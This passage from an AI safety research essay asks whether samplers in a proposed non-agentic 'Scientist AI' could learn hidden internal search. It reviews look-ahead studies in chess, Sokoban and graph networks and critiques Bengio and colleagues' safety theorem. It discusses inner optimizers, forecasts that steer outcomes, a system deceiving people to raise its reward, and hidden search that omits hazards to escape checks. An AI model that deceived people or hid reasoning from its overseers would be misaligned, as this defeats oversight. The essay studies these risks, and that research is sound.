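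Shortcuts might still help the network. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can correctly decide which nodes of a graph are connected, provided that connected nodes are at most 3^L links apart. Training finds the correct method if most of the training graphs are within that limit. Graphs beyond the limit push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many links each node has. Training on a harder target can therefore give a network a worse method, the opposite of what the argument for internal search predicts.

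The correct method in this case amounts to computing powers of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table of which nodes are linked. Each entry in the kth power is the number of k-step routes between two nodes. A network that kept those counts could, in principle, compute some flows exactly. For 40-bit strings with no two adjacent 1s, the number of valid completions comes from a power of a two-by-two matrix, and four layers would cover the 40 steps because 3^4 is 81. Such a network would look ahead without searching, because it would count the valid strings without generating any of them.

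General Boolean formulas have no such structure and far too many assignments to check. Internal search is most likely to help between these extremes, on targets where no formula gives the flows but a few candidates hold most of the reward. Even there, the sampler may miss the modes and still reach a low measured loss without searching.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-known evidence that training can produce look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and picks a move in one forward pass. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller version did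 not.

In one test, researchers replaced a chess network's activations on a single square with those from a slightly altered position. They focused on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations there at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the square altered in the position and the square where the first move lands. A small classifier trained on the network's activations also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

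These puzzles favour look-ahead by design, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. Looking ahead along one winning line also isn't a search, because a search has to compare alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network processes several lines of play and information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke the attention and feed-forward layers into simpler components and also reported parallel reasoning.

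Leela's training resembles a GFlowNet's. Its policy network outputs a distribution over moves, and training pulls that distribution towards the share of visits each move received in an explicit search. The network therefore does better if it can predict what the search will find. A GFlowNet's loss also rewards good predictions about what lies further along a branch, although the GFlowNet doesn't imitate the local search that supplies its paths.

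However, look-ahead doesn't always determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer of Leela favours the correct move but the final output does not. The look-ahead still works in these positions, but later layers override it, mostly in favour of quieter moves. Steering the network away from its bias toward safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A sampler could fail in the same way if its middle layers found a mode but its output gave that mode almost no probability. Changing the last few layers might then help more than better exploration.

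### Plans that form and change in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of how boxes move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally affects them. They also showed that training encourages the network to walk in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute.

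Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether changing a network's plan changes its behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then added vectors representing the long route to the network's internal state. The table gives the share of levels the network solved by the long route when they added the vectors at its last layer.

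| Route to change | Vectors for the long route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues also observed plans forming. The plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and they improved when the network had to stand still for five steps before moving. In some levels, the plan first followed a direct route, then switched to a longer one because the direct route was blocked.

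*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a planned route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can take over. The network it studies is the clearest known example of internal search because it generates candidates, tests them and drops the bad ones.

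But the Sokoban network runs its three layers three times per move and carries its internal state over to the next move, so a plan can develop over many moves. A standard GFlowNet lacks this advantage because it starts its computation again at every construction step. A GFlowNet with a memory of its path, like the sampler that da Silva and colleagues built, could continue a search from one step to the next without storing any of it in the partial object.

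### How much graph search can a transformer learn?

Graph problems let researchers set exactly how much look-ahead is required. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), six-layer networks were trained to predict the next node on a path to a goal in graphs of up to 41 nodes. They became nearly perfect when the training problems required varying depths of look-ahead and the usual shortcuts were removed. Training on ordinary random graphs wasn't enough, because those graphs rarely require more than a step or two of look-ahead.

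They did it by merging paths. Each node's activations store a set of nodes that it can reach. If node 1 can reach node 3 and node 3 can reach node 5, the next layer adds node 5 to node 1's set. The sets can double in size at every layer, so a few layers cover long paths. Like the matrix powers, this method looks ahead without generating and rejecting whole candidates. On larger graphs, small networks rarely learned this method, and making them bigger didn't help.

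Depth seems to be a less serious limit. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that for every k ≥ 3, some k-layer transformer can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 513 steps for 12 layers. But this result only shows that suitable weights exist. Their proof that training can find a search method applies to two-layer networks trained on carefully chosen, written-out examples of depth-first search.

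*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured what networks discover without such examples. Each graph has several branches of equal length, and the network must output the first node of the branch that leads to a given end. Each training run uses a single branch length and gives feedback only on the final answer.

| Network and method | Greatest look-ahead with above-chance results |
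|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| Best fine-tuned models, on longer branches than in training | 8 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Models trained to write out their backtracking | 20 steps (the most attempted) |

The threshold is low, since a model only has to do detectably better than chance for one number of branches. Models trained directly on six-step problems stayed at chance, but some trained on five-step problems could solve six, seven or eight steps, so they could carry out longer searches than models learned from direct training. The version with written backtracking learned 20 steps in only 20 training updates, which suggests that training might put most of a search into readable text when the model can write out its steps.

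GFlowNet training may produce look-ahead more readily than these figures suggest. The last choice in a construction depends on rewards one step away, the one before it on rewards two steps away, and so on. If training uses detailed balance, the network can learn the flows near the end first and build on them, much like the mixture of depths that worked in the 2024 experiments. Trajectory balance gives one error for the whole path, so it should help less. Nobody appears to have tested this.

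### Evidence from language models and GFlowNets

An Explainer would probably be closer to a language model than to a chess program. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a language model as planning only if it represents a later word or idea and that representation causes the model to write it. By this standard, planning in the Qwen-3 models becomes stronger with size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that a model can contain information about a later word without using it. Such information was more widespread than causally active planning sites, which appeared only in certain model sizes and families.

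*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) is the nearest study for GFlowNets. It analysed SynFlowNet, which builds molecules from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. Simple classifiers could predict many chemical properties from the network's activations, but they did almost equally well on an untrained network of the same design, so most of that information came from the input and the architecture. The study didn't test for look-ahead or search, and no published study of a GFlowNet appears to have done so. The claim that hard targets produce internal search in these samplers is still an extrapolation from work on games, graphs and language models.

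### Would an internal search make a Scientist AI unsafe?

Critics of non-agentic AI object that the label describes how people train and use a system more than what its network computes. A network trained only to predict might still contain an inner optimizer, a learned process that selects outputs by its own criterion. The network's outputs could also differ from what it computes internally. The lost chess solutions are a harmless example of this.

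In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that the danger depends on what training rewards. They forbid the consequences of deploying the Predictor's answers from influencing its training objective, its updates or the choice of which saved version to use. Suppose the Predictor forecasts that people will stop using a reservoir, and the published forecast scares them away. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true, it would favour forecasts that make themselves come true. Under the ban, the Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data. A later dataset can include what happened at the reservoir as an ordinary observation, but that outcome can't count for or against the Predictor that made the forecast.

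Exploring hypotheses is compatible with this ban. An explorer may search hard for theories that are unfamiliar or that the main sampler gets wrong, and may earn a bonus for proposing them. But proposing that a compound breaks down into a poison doesn't change the recorded measurements, the theory's prior or its likelihood, and the explorer can't raise the theory's score by making the compound break down. By contrast, a system rewarded for reducing illness in the town could raise its score by changing what people do, possibly by deceiving them.

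The distinction is less clear when a system chooses laboratory tests or uses online tools, because those actions affect the world. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose tool calls, provided its success is measured by a better fit to the posterior. They acknowledge that their analysis would not cover training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own interactions.

Bengio and colleagues also try to state the ban mathematically. If two possible futures follow the same past and the prior treats them as interchangeable, swapping them should leave the training process unchanged. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published forecasts. A predictor that steers the marker towards +5 from both sides fails the test, because swapping left and right changes its behaviour. But a predictor that steers it towards 0 passes, because swapping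 left and right leaves 0 in place. The condition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify from a system's outputs.

### The 2026 safety theorem

Without a reward for consequences, training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The theorem bounds the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers at all. The Bayesian posterior is the judge of how likely the harm is. The bound is

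$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If all randomly initialized networks were sorted into narrow bands by loss, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ caps the factor by which training can increase the share within a band. If no band had more than one dangerous network per billion, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

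The proof only adds up the bands, so its result depends on the sizes of $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest because training has no signal that points towards the dangerous networks.

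The chatbot figure is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the misjudgements as independent. Suppose the 10,000 messages are all harmful for the same reason, and the Predictor has missed the theory that explains it. That one gap could cause every misjudgement. If the gap had a 1% chance of occurring, so would the whole pattern, even without an inner optimizer. Missed modes could plausibly cause such gaps.

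Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem. Their more detailed bound weakens if the dangerous errors lie in directions where many networks have nearly the same loss. They also require training to give a minimum weight to the questions a guardrail will be used to answer, which should reveal more of these errors. This helps only if the training signal for those questions is sound, and it may not be if no hypothesis in training includes the hazard.

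The theorem also depends on a claim about networks that predict the world well. Random initialization almost never produces such a network, so experimenters can't draw a thousand of them and count the dangerous ones. According to the paper, finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

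Chess and Sokoban networks provide indirect evidence about $C_{\text{bad}}$. Planning must be extremely rare in random networks, but training produced it because it was useful. A search for hypotheses that fit the data might likewise become common among Predictors with low loss, and it would be harmless as long as it selected for fit. The theorem's assumptions then require that few of those networks select for something else, and that training doesn't favour the ones that do. In the games, the plans researchers found mostly served the task that training rewarded, which is mildly reassuring. But those networks learned from winning moves and solved levels, so they provide little evidence about a network trained only to match a posterior.

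The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the bound on $C_{\text{bad}}$. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, it becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior itself. How much computation it takes to approach a rugged posterior is still unknown.

### Does the theorem cover the Explainer?

Formally, it does in part. Bengio and colleagues use "the Predictor" to mean the whole prediction, including any average over statements that the Explainer proposes. So if bad proposals made the final answers dangerous, the system would count as dangerous under the theorem.

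The arguments for small constants are harder to extend. The ban on rewarding consequences applies to the Predictor's training, and the paper doesn't specify a separate loss for the Explainer. Training the Explainer only on how much its proposals improved predictions on fixed data would comply with the ban. Training it on users' ratings of its explanations would reward it for pleasing them, and its proposals would also influence what the Predictor learned. A full safety case would need to treat the training of both components as one process and bound the enrichment in it.

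The Explainer would also benefit most from internal search, since it has to pick a few useful statements from an enormous number for each new question. Bengio and colleagues expect the written statements to make harmful reasoning visible, and the Predictor judges whether each one is true. But if a hidden search left out "the compound breaks down", the remaining statements could all be true and look reasonable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs a network can't express in words could also escape their checks.

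### An experiment on harder and harder targets

The two-branch graphs from the start of this section would make a good first test. Each sample uses a new graph, and a computer can calculate the correct flows exactly. Experimenters could lengthen the branches to require more look-ahead and, separately, add branches to create more modes. Training on paths drawn evenly from all branches would rule out poor exploration as the cause of a failure.

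Two comparison samplers would help rule out other explanations. One would train on a single fixed graph, where memorization is enough, and the other on graphs where the label of each branch's first node gives a clue to the reward. The main causal test would use pairs of graphs that differ only in which end node has the reward of 9. Experimenters would copy the activations for both end nodes from one graph's forward pass into the other's and see whether the sampler's first choice changed.

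| How the network chooses | Result on new graphs | Result without the hint | Probability of the original better branch after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fails | Fails | Little change |
| Shortcut | Works if the hint is present | Fails | Little change |
| Look-ahead | Works up to some depth | Works up to some depth | Falls from 0.9 towards 0.1 |

The copy has to happen in an early layer, before information about the end nodes moves elsewhere. Any classifier applied to the activations also needs an untrained network as a control, as the SynFlowNet study showed.

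A positive result would establish that the network looks ahead, but it might do so by merging paths rather than searching through candidates. Experimenters could test for such a search by giving the sampler a new Boolean formula with 12 variables each time. Each formula has only 4,096 possible assignments, so the correct flows are still easy to compute. They could keep the number of solutions constant and make the formulas more rugged by choosing ones whose solutions lie further apart.

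Researchers would then try to read complete assignments from the middle layers. If the network searches, some of these candidates should violate one of the formula's conditions and disappear in later layers, as blocked routes do in networks that play Sokoban. Adding a candidate to the activations should change the sampler's first choice. If training on hard targets favors search, networks trained on more rugged formulas should show more of these discarded candidates, until the number of layers limits the search. At that point, running the same layers several times should reduce the error. If the error grew with ruggedness and no candidates appeared, the network would probably be relying on shortcuts or missing modes.

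Finally, experimenters could compare the rewards of the candidates the network keeps with the rewards of those it drops. They could do this even among assignments that satisfy every condition by giving some of them higher rewards than others. If the network regularly dropped high-reward candidates and kept low-reward ones, its search would be following some criterion other than the target.
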